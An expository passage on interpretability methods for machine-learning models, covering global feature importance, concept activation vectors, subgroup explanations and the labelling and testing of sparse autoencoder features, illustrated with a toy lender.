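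This can happen even with a linear model. Ewald and colleagues trained one that included the terms $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, where $x_2$ was almost a copy of $x_1$ and neither was related to the target. The terms nearly cancel on real data, but shuffling either input stops them cancelling, so both appear to matter. A conditional version of the method avoids this by drawing replacement values that are plausible given the other inputs, but it instead measures whether an input adds information that the others don't provide.

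### Withholding an input

*Leave-one-out importance* measures how much predictive power is lost when an input isn't available at all. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it for squared error as

$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_{-j})\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the best possible prediction from all the inputs, and $\mu_{-j}$ is the best possible prediction without input $j$. Dividing by the variance of $Y$ gives the loss in $R^2$, the share of variance that a model explains.

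In the toy lender, take the score itself as $Y$. It is always 4 or −4 and averages zero, so its variance is 16.

- Without income, we still know the score of every self-employed applicant. For an employed applicant the best guess is 0, with a squared error of 16. Half the applicants are employed, so the average error is 8.
- Without savings, the same happens with the groups reversed, and the average error is again 8.
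- Without employment status, we know the score whenever income and savings are equal, because both rules then give the same result. When they differ, which is half the time, the best guess is 0 and the squared error is 16. The average error is 8.

Each input's share is therefore 8/16, or half the variance, and the three shares add up to 1.5. The total exceeds 1 because the inputs affect the score jointly. Working out an employed applicant's score requires knowing both income and employment status, so some of the same variance is counted in both shares. A pie chart would misrepresent the shares because they overlap.

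Duplicated inputs have the opposite effect. If a dataset records income twice, withholding either copy doesn't make the predictions worse, so both get a score of zero, even if the model relies heavily on them. That score is right for someone deciding whether to stop collecting one copy, but it doesn't mean the model ignores income.

Estimating $\mu_{-j}$ usually requires training a new model without the input, and the new model can learn to use substitutes that the original ignored. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) calls retraining for every input a major practical limitation. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the estimates also contain errors when the new models fit poorly.

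### Shapley effects

*Shapley effects* divide the variance so that the shares do add up to 1. They use the Shapley formula from local attribution, but Amoukou and Brunel point out that the quantity being divided is different:

$$v(S) = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\big)}{\text{Var}(Y)},$$

the share of variance that the inputs in $S$ can explain by themselves. Learning another input never lowers this share, so Shapley effects are never negative and can't cancel.

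For the toy lender, income and savings each explain a quarter of the variance alone, and employment status alone explains none. Income and employment status together explain half, a quarter more than they do separately, and so do savings and employment status. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that when inputs are independent, each gets its own effect plus an equal share of the interactions it takes part in. So income and savings each get $\tfrac14 + \tfrac18 = 0.375$, and employment status gets $\tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = 0.25$.

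| Measure | Income | Savings | Employment | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed Shapley value | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does the input raise or lower the score on balance? |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 1 | How many points does it typically account for? |
| Permutation importance (share of variance) | 1 | 1 | 1 | How much worse are this model's predictions with wrong values of the input? |
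| Leave-one-out importance (share of variance) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much predictive power is lost without it? |
| Shapley effect | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | What is its share of the variance, with interactions split equally? |

Permutation importance is twice leave-one-out importance here because shuffling makes the model score people using someone else's income, which causes larger errors than using the average income.

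Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that Shapley effects take far more computation than leave-one-out importance and have little advantage over it. Shapley effects sum over every subset of inputs, most of which would make poor models, and they question why an input's performance in a poor model should matter. Shapley effects also don't solve the problem of correlation. If the output depends on only one of $d$ identical inputs, that input gets only $1/d$ of the credit, and the other $d-1$ inputs share the rest. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a slightly modified leave-one-out measure, which seems right for most purposes because anyone can check how much the error rises without the input. Shapley effects make more sense when the shares have to add up to 100%.

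### The shape of an influence

An importance score doesn't show whether the output rises or falls with an input, or where it levels off. A *partial dependence* curve does. It sets input $j$ to the same value $x$ in every case and averages the outputs:

$$\text{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x, x_{i,-j}).$$

In the toy lender, the average curve for income rises from −2 to 2. The average curve for employment status is flat at zero, even though withholding employment status loses half the variance, because switching everyone to self-employment raises some scores and lowers others by the same amount. Drawing a separate line for each applicant shows these differences. For income, the lines rise from −4 to 4 for employed applicants and are flat for self-employed applicants.

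Partial dependence also requires combinations that may not exist. To plot house prices against floor area, it would price a one-room house of 300 square metres. Averaging only over real houses of each size avoids this, but the curve would then include the effect of the extra rooms that larger houses have. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed *accumulated local effects* to solve both problems:

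$$\text{ALE}_j(x) = \int_{z_0}^{x} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j} \,\middle|\, X_j = z\right] dz - \text{constant}.$$

The analyst divides the floor areas into narrow intervals. For each house between 100 and 110 square metres, the analyst runs the model at 100 and at 110, keeping the number of rooms fixed, and averages the differences. Adding up the averages from one interval to the next gives the curve. The analyst runs the model only on houses close to real ones, but has to judge how wide to make the intervals. The curve is also still an average, so it can hide opposite effects, as partial dependence does.

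### Text, images and human-chosen concepts

All these formulas require input $j$ to mean the same thing in every case, as it does in a table. In text, the third token may be a name in one prompt and a comma in the next, so the average influence of third tokens is meaningless. The same is true of a given pixel position across photographs. Before averaging, the analyst has to decide which parts of different texts count as the same input.

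One option is to pool every occurrence of a word. The word's score then depends on whether the analyst averages over all examples or only those that contain it. In the classifier that relied on the header word "Posting", the word appeared in 22% of the training examples, so averaging over all posts would give it less than a quarter of the score it would get from averaging over the posts that contain it. Pooling by word also mixes different meanings, such as a river bank and a savings bank. Another option is to pool spans that play the same role, such as the user's question or an attached document, which works well when prompts follow a template. Retraining a large language model for each word or span is infeasible, so the analyst has to ablate them in the existing model's input, and that model may never have been trained on text with such gaps.

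Concepts such as stripes or dead tissue can be pooled across images that share no pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors, the method from the pathology example, for this. To find the direction for stripes, the analyst trains a linear classifier to tell striped images from random ones by their activations at one layer. The vector $v_C$ is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images. For an image $x$ with activations $a(x)$, and with $h_k$ as the rest of the network up to the logit for class $k$, the sensitivity to the concept is

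$$S_C(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

The score for a class is the fraction of its images for which $S_C(x)$ is positive. If slightly increasing the "stripes" concept would raise the zebra logit for 90% of zebra images, the score is 0.9. The score does not reflect the size of the effect, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra image scores 1.

Even a random set of images produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. They checked the method on networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with written captions, some of which were wrong. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed how far each network relied on the picture, and the concept scores closely matched this accuracy for the two classes they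 report. Fifty people who tried to judge that reliance from heatmaps of individual images were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Later work found the scores less stable than this suggests. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same test can give 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that the variance of the vector falls in inverse proportion to the number of random images. The score can still fluctuate, because a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign for images with a sensitivity near zero. They therefore also analyse averaging over several runs. *GCAV* (2025) reports that scores also vary by layer, with "striped" scoring extremely high at some layers of one image classifier and almost zero at others.

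### Results depend on the dataset

If 90% of the toy lender's applicants were employed instead of half, the scoring rule would stay the same, but the leave-one-out shares would change from 0.5 each to 0.9 for income, 0.1 for savings and 0.18 for employment status. A global explanation therefore has to be reported with the dataset it was computed on. For a language model, a ranking based on coding questions may be wrong for medical questions.

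Concept tests also depend on what else appears in the concept's examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows a vector for "building" that also responds to sky. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm such correlations do. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without any artificial microscope-lens marks, so it can't have learned to treat the marks as a sign of melanoma. They then audited it on images with the marks added, raising the correlation between marks and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe, which measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept in the activations, gave the marks up to 12% of the total importance. Scores from concept activation vectors also stayed high. Repeating the test with new random images wouldn't help, because the correlation would remain.

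Their alternative considers all the concepts together and measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations each one explains, given the others and the diagnosis. The marks explained less than 1% of the variance in each of the last two layers. The method also reports the variance that none of the concepts explains, which can reveal that the list is missing a concept. When two concepts overlap, it assigns the shared variance to whichever contributes more, so it could still miss a weaker shortcut that overlaps with a stronger one.

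### Is a global explanation harder to compute?

It seems obvious that explaining every output must be harder than explaining one. For one kind of explanation, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, proved the opposite for neural networks. They study *sufficient subsets*, mainly for yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A set of inputs $S$ is sufficient for one case $x$ if fixing those inputs guarantees the decision, whatever values $z$ the others take:

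$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

It is globally sufficient if this holds for every $x$ as well.

Suppose the toy lender approves scores of 4 and refuses scores of −4. For the employed applicant with high income and high savings, income and employment status are enough to guarantee approval. Income and savings are also enough, because someone with both high is approved under either rule. This decision therefore has two equally small explanations. In the worst case, the number of minimal explanations for a single decision grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and finding the smallest means searching among them.

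Globally, a neural network has only one minimal sufficient set of inputs. An algorithm can find it by starting with all $n$ inputs and trying to remove each in turn, in any order, which takes $n$ checks. Finding the smallest sufficient subset is coNP-complete globally and $\Sigma_2^P$-complete locally, and most theorists believe the local problem is strictly harder.

Global understanding is still difficult. Each of the $n$ checks is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. The unique global set contains every input that can ever change the decision, even if only in combinations that never occur. For the toy lender that is all three inputs, and for a language model it would probably be nearly every position in the prompt. The set also doesn't show how much an input matters, in which direction, or for whom.

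The result also reverses when we ask whether an input is necessary. For a particular decision, we can check a yes-or-no input by flipping it and running the network again. Checking whether that input is necessary for every possible decision is coNP-complete.

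## Finding subgroups and explaining them by their inputs

The toy lender scores employed people on income and self-employed people on savings, so every average over all applicants mixes the two rules. Someone who suspects that employment status matters can compute the same averages separately for each group. Often nobody knows which groups to look at, so an algorithm has to search for them.

### Choosing the groups

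If the question is about particular people, such as the women who applied to a lender, the analyst should name the groups before seeing any results. This also leaves less room to pick out a striking group afterwards. The drawback is that the analyst will find only the differences somebody thought to look for.

An algorithm that searches for groups needs a measure of which cases are alike. It can compare their inputs, the model's errors on them, or their local explanations. Groups with similar inputs are easy to describe, but an input that has no effect on the model's output can shape them as much as one that does. Groups with high error rates show a developer where to look for faults, though the model may be wrong about two members for different reasons. Groups with similar explanations are the best suited to a subgroup explanation, but their members may have so little else in common that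 nobody can describe which cases belong to the group.

Gao, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, compared grouping cases by their inputs with grouping them by their explanations. They gave each group one linear explanation and tested how well it predicted the model's output on slightly altered versions of unseen cases. On three text datasets, grouping by explanations predicted the label chosen by BERT, an early language model, 74–77% of the time, compared with 63–69% for grouping by inputs. On three tabular datasets, where the model was a support vector regression rather than a neural network, grouping by inputs did better each time. On cars' fuel consumption, for example, its error was 0.157, compared with 0.368 for grouping by explanations. Distances between cases are probably more meaningful in a table with 7 to 100 columns than in text with over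 17,000 possible words, where two reviews can express the same opinion in almost entirely different words. Learning the groups and their explanations together outperformed both approaches on all six datasets.

With more groups, each explanation can fit its members more closely, but there are fewer cases to estimate it from and more explanations to read. When Gao and colleagues tested this on newsgroup posts, accuracy on unseen posts rose up to about 15 groups and then slowly fell. In *Group Explainability Through Local Approximation*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues built a classifier out of simple models, one for each group. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.78 with about 3 groups to 0.89 with about 58, but most people would not want to read that many models.

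One common way to choose the number is the *silhouette score*, which for case $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the case's average distance to the rest of its own group, and $b_i$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. The analyst tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one with the highest average score. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) did this for a network that identifies three species of iris. The average score was 0.65 with two groups, 0.95 with three and 0.78 with four. With one exception, the three groups matched the species the network predicted.

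New cases also have to be placed in a group. Setzu and colleagues review some methods that define groups by readable rules, such as "self-employed and under 30", and others that don't describe their groups. Their own method assigns a case to the group with the nearest centre, which is easy for a computer but hard for a person. Gao and colleagues describe each group by a few inputs that are typically high or low in it, for example American cars with many cylinders. Five people matched new cases to these groups correctly 92% of the time for film reviews and 96% for cars. With three other methods, they were correct at most 76% and 84% of the time, although each figure is based on only 25 answers.

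### Regional leave-one-out importance

The regional method of Amoukou and Brunel groups cases by how much each input matters for them. It starts from leave-one-out importance, but keeps a separate number for each case before averaging anything. For case $i$ and input $j$, that number is

$$\Delta_j(x_i) = \frac{\big(y_i - f_{-j}(x_i)\big)^2 - \big(y_i - f_0(x_i)\big)^2}{\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

When the method is used to explain a model, $y_i$ is the model's own output. The analyst trains $f_0$ to predict $y_i$ from all the inputs, and $f_{-j}$ to predict it without input $j$. The method therefore needs only a table of inputs and outputs, with no access to the model.

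For the toy lender, $f_0$ is always right, and leaving out an input gives a squared error of 0 or 16, as before. Dividing by the variance, which is also 16, gives importances of 0 or 1.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, income and savings equal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Employed, income and savings different | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-employed, income and savings equal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
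| Self-employed, income and savings different | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The analyst then clusters these rows. For two clusters, standard K-means searches for the split with the smallest average squared distance to the cluster centres. Splitting by employment status gives 0.25, and splitting by whether income and savings are equal gives 0.5, so the clusters are the employed and the self-employed. The silhouette score would be higher with four clusters, one for each row, because the members of each would then be identical. Four clusters would be defensible, but those containing employed people would differ only in whether a change of status would alter the score.

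Averaging the scores within each cluster gives its explanation. Among the employed, income gets 1 and savings gets 0, meaning that income accounts for all the variance and savings for none. Among the self-employed, the figures are reversed. Averaging over all the applicants gives each input 0.5, as before for the whole dataset. Employment status gets 0.5 in both clusters, even though it never varies within them, because $f_{-j}$ was trained on all the applicants. Retraining $f_{-j}$ within each cluster would reduce this score to zero, but Amoukou and Brunel report that the method performs similarly with and without retraining.

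To place a new applicant, the method adds up the distances between the applicant's inputs and those of each cluster's members, then picks the cluster with the smallest total. As Amoukou and Brunel write it, this rule wrongly favors smaller clusters. Suppose the dataset has 90 employed and 10 self-employed people, with all three inputs coded as +1 or −1. Summing the differences across inputs, a new employed applicant is on average 2 away from each employed person and 4 away from each self-employed person. The totals are 180 and 40, so the rule would place the applicant among the self-employed. Using average distances instead of totals fixes this.

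Errors in the clusters change the importances proportionally. If a tenth of the "employed" cluster were really self-employed, income would have an importance of 0.9 and savings 0.1.

Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on three artificial functions that switch between rules. The table shows how often, over 50 runs, each method's top-ranked inputs for a case were the ones the function used for that case.

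| Method | Six inputs, one switch | Ten inputs, one switch, curved terms | Ten inputs, two switches, products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional, clustering by importances | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| Regional, clustering by inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Regional, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Leave-one-out over the whole dataset | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

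The Shapley figure for the six-input function is hard to reconcile with theory, as explained earlier, so the comparisons between regional versions are more informative. When the method is given the true regions, it is nearly perfect even on the hardest function, so most of its errors there come from the clustering. Varying the number of clusters between 2 and 20 made little difference, with K-means scoring 96–98% on the six-input function and 57–64% on the hardest one.

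Clustering by importances also produced groups that were easier to describe. Amoukou and Brunel trained a small decision tree to predict which cluster a case of the six-input function belonged to. The tree split first on the input that switches the rule when the clusters were based on importances, but on an input the function never uses when they were based on inputs.

On two real tabular datasets, they set the top-ranked inputs to zero and measured how much worse a tree-based model became. The regional method did best on the diabetes data. On the California data, it did best for the top three inputs, but another regional method was slightly ahead after that. None of the tests involved a neural network.

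Squared errors also don't show the direction of an effect. Suppose a lender scores employed people at 4 × savings and self-employed people at −4 × savings. Savings and employment status both have an importance of 1 for every applicant, so these importances can't be used to group applicants. Amoukou and Brunel raise an equivalent example and suggest adding the signed difference $f - f_{-j}$ to each case's numbers. Here that difference equals the score, so the clusters would separate high scorers from low scorers but mix the two rules. Recording how each person's score changes when savings rise would separate the two rules.

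### Starting from local explanations

Most other methods start from local explanations, such as those from LIME or SHAP. Ibrahim and colleagues treat each explanation as a ranking of the inputs, ignoring signs, and group cases with similar rankings. The explanation for each group's most central case represents that group. They tested this on a small network and 2,000 cases, half of which depended only on input A and half only on input B. Grouping can't correct poor local explanations, so the results depended on the method that produced them. LIME gave groups of 953 and 1,047. Integrated gradients gave groups of 610 and 1,390, and these sizes varied greatly with the choice of reference.

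*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues) groups cases at several levels instead of fixing one number of groups. The method fits a linear explanation to every case and penalises differences between explanations. As the penalty grows, explanations merge and stay merged, which produces a tree with local explanations as its leaves, one global explanation at its root and groups in between. For a model of pump failures in 2,500 oil wells, one middle level had two groups with the same type of pump. Experts recognised that the two groups' pumps came from different manufacturers and behave differently. A user can also specify in advance which cases should have similar explanations.

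Local explanations can also contain information from outside the group, like the misplaced point for savings in the employed applicant's Shapley values. Clustering those values would find the right groups but wrongly show savings as important for employed applicants. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by recomputing the local explanations using only members of the same group, regrouping, and repeating both steps until the result stops improving. For employed applicants, this removes the point for savings.

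Meng and colleagues also propose criteria for judging any set of groups. There should be few of them, they shouldn't overlap, and the explanations within each should be similar. They measure this similarity by the spread

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{x \in C_k} \big\|\phi^{(k)}(x) - \bar\phi^{(k)}\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi^{(k)}(x)$ is the explanation of case $x$ in group $C_k$ and $\bar\phi^{(k)}$ is the group's average. A group's explanation should also stay the same if someone randomises the model's outputs outside the group, and repeated runs should find the same groups.

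Their method does well on most of these criteria and badly on the last. For a model that predicts bicycle rentals, recomputing the explanations cut the error on the randomisation test from 3.19 to 0.50. But agreement between repeated runs on which data points belonged together was only 44%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. A method that splits the data with a decision tree reached 100% agreement, though its spread was more than three times as large. The stable tree may be the better option for an auditor who has to defend the choice of groups.

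### Slices of text where one model does better

Grouping cases by a model's errors is called *slice discovery*, where a slice is a group of cases on which the model does unusually badly. It is often unclear what counts as an error in text that a language model generates, so *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead compares two models to find kinds of text that one predicts better than the other.

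They describe each word of a large text collection by 770 numbers. The first 768 come from a separate language model and represent the word in its context. The last two are the probabilities that the compared models gave the word. A sparse autoencoder then learns 3,000 directions from these lists, with about 50 active per word. It works like the autoencoders described earlier, but it learns from descriptions of text rather than the compared models' activations, so it finds groups of words rather than mechanisms. The probabilities need extra weight, or the 768 numbers about meaning would outweigh them. If they get too much weight, the words in a group no longer share a meaning.

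The 50 words that activate a direction most strongly form a slice. Tjuatja and Neubig keep a slice only if it has at least 10 words and the median difference between the models exceeds 0.1 in probability or 1 in log-probability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) writes a label for each slice and checks it in a second round, and the researchers correct or discard labels that fail.

They applied this to about 80 million words and several versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models. Perplexity is the usual summary of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Llama's 7-billion-parameter base model scored 9.9 and its chat version 13.9, but the chat version was better on 17 of the 26 slices that separated them, including "were" after "if you" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. The base model was better at lines crediting a library as the source of a document. The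 Llama and OLMo base models of the same size differed by less than 0.1 in perplexity, but more slices separated them than separated any other pair.

The number of slices is a poor measure of how different two models are, because slices can repeat. Four of the slices on which the smaller OLMo model beat the larger one all describe references to original illustrations in HTML files. The labels can also be misleading. One slice on which the larger Llama model did better was labeled "descriptions of landscape features", but after the researchers removed the words that didn't fit that label, the median difference in probability was only 0.003, so the models hardly differed on the words the label described.

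### How subgroup claims go wrong

Groups that nobody can describe often look like convincing clusters on a chart. To test whether a group can be described, researchers can train a small decision tree to predict membership from the inputs, then measure its accuracy on cases it hasn't seen. If the tree predicts poorly or needs dozens of branches, the group isn't ready to report. A stricter test is to ask people to sort new cases using only the group's description.

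Small groups produce extreme results by chance. If a lender wrongly refuses 6 of the 20 people in a group, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 52%. With 60 wrong refusals out of 200, it narrows to between 24% and 37%. Every subgroup figure should therefore appear with the group's size and a confidence interval. A minimum size, like the 10 words required for a slice, removes the worst cases, but results for a group of 11 are still unreliable.

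Searching through many groups makes this worse. An auditor who combines two sexes, five age bands and two employment statuses has 20 groups to test. Even if the lender treats all the groups alike, testing each at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests.

That correction would change one of BehaviorBox's results. Tjuatja and Neubig picked eight strings from their slices and checked whether the model that predicted each string better also wrote it more often. Six of the eight differences were significant at the 5% level. Dividing that threshold by eight lowers it to 0.6%, and only the differences for tabs, commas and "https" remain significant.

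Algorithms that search for groups examine far more candidates, and a simple count of tests doesn't cover everything they tried. It is safer to find the groups in one part of the data and measure them in another. BehaviorBox selects its slices and measures the gaps on the same words, so it probably overestimates the gaps. Tjuatja and Neubig also found that a different random starting point gives partly different slices, so a slice is more trustworthy if it appears in several runs.

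The average for a subgroup can also hide variation. If half of the women who apply to the toy lender are self-employed, the average effects for women are 2 for income and 2 for savings, which are the same misleading averages as for all applicants. The spread formula detects this variation because each woman's effects are either (4, 0) or (0, 4), at a squared distance of 8 from the average. Among employed women, the spread is zero. When the spread is large, the analyst should split the group further and report each part separately.

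An explanation can also be accurate overall but inaccurate for a minority. Suppose 90% of the toy lender's applicants are employed and the rest are self-employed, and someone explains the model as "the score is 4 × income". That is right for every employed applicant and for the half of the self-employed whose income and savings are equal, so it predicts 95% of all scores correctly but only 50% of the scores for the self-employed. To detect this, researchers can compute the agreement between explanation and model separately for each group that matters, and publish the lowest figure along with the average.

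## Naming internal features and testing the names

Income and savings already had names, so an explanation was complete once we knew how much each one mattered. An internal feature has only an index number. Before anyone can use feature 14880 in an explanation, someone has to find out what activates it and how it affects the output. Because a dictionary can contain millions of features, researchers have language models write the labels and do much of the testing.

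### Writing a label

To label a feature, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record where the feature is active, and show some of those passages to a second language model, which writes a short description of what they have in common. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) labelled 36,864 features of a small model this way, using the 16 passages that activated each feature most strongly.

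The passages that activate a feature most strongly may not be typical. If a feature responds strongly to Python error messages and weakly to complaints of any kind, a labeller shown only the strongest passages will see only the error messages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, in which the labeller sees up to ten of the strongest passages plus five from each quarter of the feature's range of activity. The test passages come from different articles. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's.

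### Scoring a label on new texts

A good label should let a reader predict where the feature will be active. The table lists the common tests. The definitions of the first three follow *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Procedure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A language model reads the label and judges which passages activate the feature | Labels that are too broad, if the inactive passages are about unrelated things |
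| Fuzzing | A language model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit the label | Clues in how a program placed the marks |
| Simulation | A language model predicts the feature's activity on every token, and researchers correlate this with the real activity | Errors about weak activity, which hardly affect the correlation |
| Generation | A language model writes new texts that fit the label, and researchers check whether they activate the feature | Anything else that also activates the feature |
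| Intervention | Researchers change the feature's activity and check whether the output moves as the label implies | Effects in contexts or at strengths they didn't try |

Broad labels can score well on detection. Suppose a feature is active only on passages about heart surgery, and its label is "medical text". If 2% of random passages are medical, a scorer that follows the label will accept every active passage and reject 98% of the inactive ones, for an average accuracy of 99%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder cases, where the labelled feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. In practice, labels can be too broad to tell features apart. Marcílio-Jr and Eler list at least six features whose labels are about decorative symbols that mark menus, lists or headings.

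A simple rule can also do well on fuzzing tests without reading the labels. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of internal features and their labels. The software that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 words in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones. A rule that only counts the marked words, and is given the number marked in inactive passages, was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. On 500 new features, a similar rule without that information was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

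The language models don't seem to have used the number of marks, and removing the clues didn't change the average score of the one model Chen retested. So the published scores aren't necessarily inflated, but a score of 84% is weak evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label does better. Chen recommends publishing the rule's score alongside the label's. The labels do contain some information. On passages cut at random points, predictions from the real labels had an average correlation of 0.33 with the features' activity, compared with 0.01 when Chen shuffled the labels between features.

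Scores for individual features are also unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the tests with different text collections, random samples of passages, labelling models and label wordings. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. For detection, the most stable test, the share was 0.82–0.93 when only the label's wording changed, but 0.07–0.18 when they drew a new sample of passages. For fuzzing, it was only 0.24–0.27 even when just the wording changed.

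Average scores for a whole dictionary barely moved, so this instability is easy to overlook. It may arise partly because many features have similar true scores, so a little noise can reorder them. Someone who wants the ten best-labelled features should still average each feature's score over several samples before choosing.

### Newer ways to write labels

SAGE, a system from Han and colleagues, uses experiments to test and revise feature labels. GPT-5 proposes four labels for a feature and writes a test text for each. The system measures how active the feature is on each text, then accepts, revises or rejects the label and tries again. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activity, and narrowed the label to "can't". For a feature about locks in multithreaded code, SAGE confirmed that a sentence about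 a door lock did not activate it.

Across three models and four layers of each, texts written from SAGE's labels activated the features more reliably than texts written from Neuronpedia's labels. The largest gain was from 0.12 to 0.67, at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b. SAGE improves its labels by writing texts and checking whether they activate the feature, so it was likely to do well on that test. SAGE's labels had less of an advantage in predicting activity on existing text, where the gains ranged from zero to 0.18. Each of the twelve comparisons used only ten features.

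In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) label features without using example texts. They add a feature's direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model, at the layer the direction came from, and train the later layers to write the feature's label. After training on 48,000 labelled features, the best version agreed with Neuronpedia's label for 52–56% of new features sampled from the whole dictionary, compared with below 2% before training. At a layer closer to the output, a version with half as much training agreed only about a quarter of the time.

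Matching a Neuronpedia label does not show that a new label is correct, because the Neuronpedia labels are also guesses from example texts. The test also used only features whose Neuronpedia labels another language model had judged to be good. Sometimes the new label is better. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer's label was "forever", which was always the most active token. The method's main advantage is speed, since labelling a new dictionary for the same layer needs no further training or search for examples, but the labels still need testing on texts.

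### A car repair feature in a hospital

A label can pass these tests on general text and fail in the setting where someone wants to use it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, ran hospital discharge summaries through Gemma-2-2B while looking for features linked to patients' race. Feature 14880 at layer 12 was often active on mentions of surgical replacements, such as those of aortic and mitral valves, but Neuronpedia's label for it was "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs".

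The label had some basis, because the feature's strongest examples on Neuronpedia were about replacing parts such as drives. But a doctor who read it in an explanation of a patient's risk score would assume the model was malfunctioning. When Ahsan and Wallace repeated the labelling procedure on the discharge summaries, the feature's label became "medical procedures, interventions, or replacements, often involving valves or other devices". Another feature, labelled as highway development, responded to blood flow and dialysis, apparently because surgeons also use the word "bypass".

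The new labels suit hospital text, but they would be just as misleading in a car workshop. Feature 14880 probably responds to replacing parts of any kind, and each label describes what that looks like in one collection of text. Both are subgroup explanations, in the terms used for the toy lender. A detection test on held-out general text wouldn't reveal the problem, because almost none of its passages would come from a hospital. It's safest to write and test labels on the kind of text the explanation will cover.

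### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

Example passages show which texts activate a feature, but not which texts fail to activate it, so they can't establish that a feature for harmful requests responds to all such requests. To test how reliably features respond, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's *sensitivity* is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. They left the feature's label out of the prompt because a bad label would make a good feature look unreliable.

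In a million-feature dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 features had labels that scored at least 0.9. Most of these features were active on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (6%) were not, and 23 of those were active on no more than a fifth. People compared the texts that failed to activate a feature with the original passages and rated 79% of them "indistinguishable", almost the same as the 83% for real examples. So the fault was usually in the feature, not the new texts.

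These figures probably make the dictionary look better than it is, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude features that were rarely active or needed a long context, leaving only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. Larger dictionaries offer more specific features, but average sensitivity falls from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

### What a feature does

A label can correctly describe what activates a feature, the focus so far, without describing the feature's effect on the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) proposes writing one label for what activates the feature and another for its effect. It tests the input label on prompts that should activate the feature and on similar prompts that shouldn't. The output label scores higher if it covers tokens that become more likely when researchers intervene on the feature, and lower if it also covers tokens that become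 less likely.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read a feature's likely effects from the weights, without running any text. For a feature with encoder direction $e_j$ and decoder direction $d_j$, they compute

$$\ell^{\text{in}}_j = W_E\, e_j, \qquad \ell^{\text{out}}_j = W_U\, \text{norm}(d_j).$$

$W_E$ holds the vector that represents each token at the start of the model, and $W_U$ converts the residual stream into logits at the end. Projecting a feature's vector through either matrix gives one number per token in the vocabulary. The numbers from $W_E$ estimate which tokens activate the feature, and those from $W_U$ estimate which tokens it makes more likely. One feature of Gemma-2-9B makes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" more likely, so it is easy to name.

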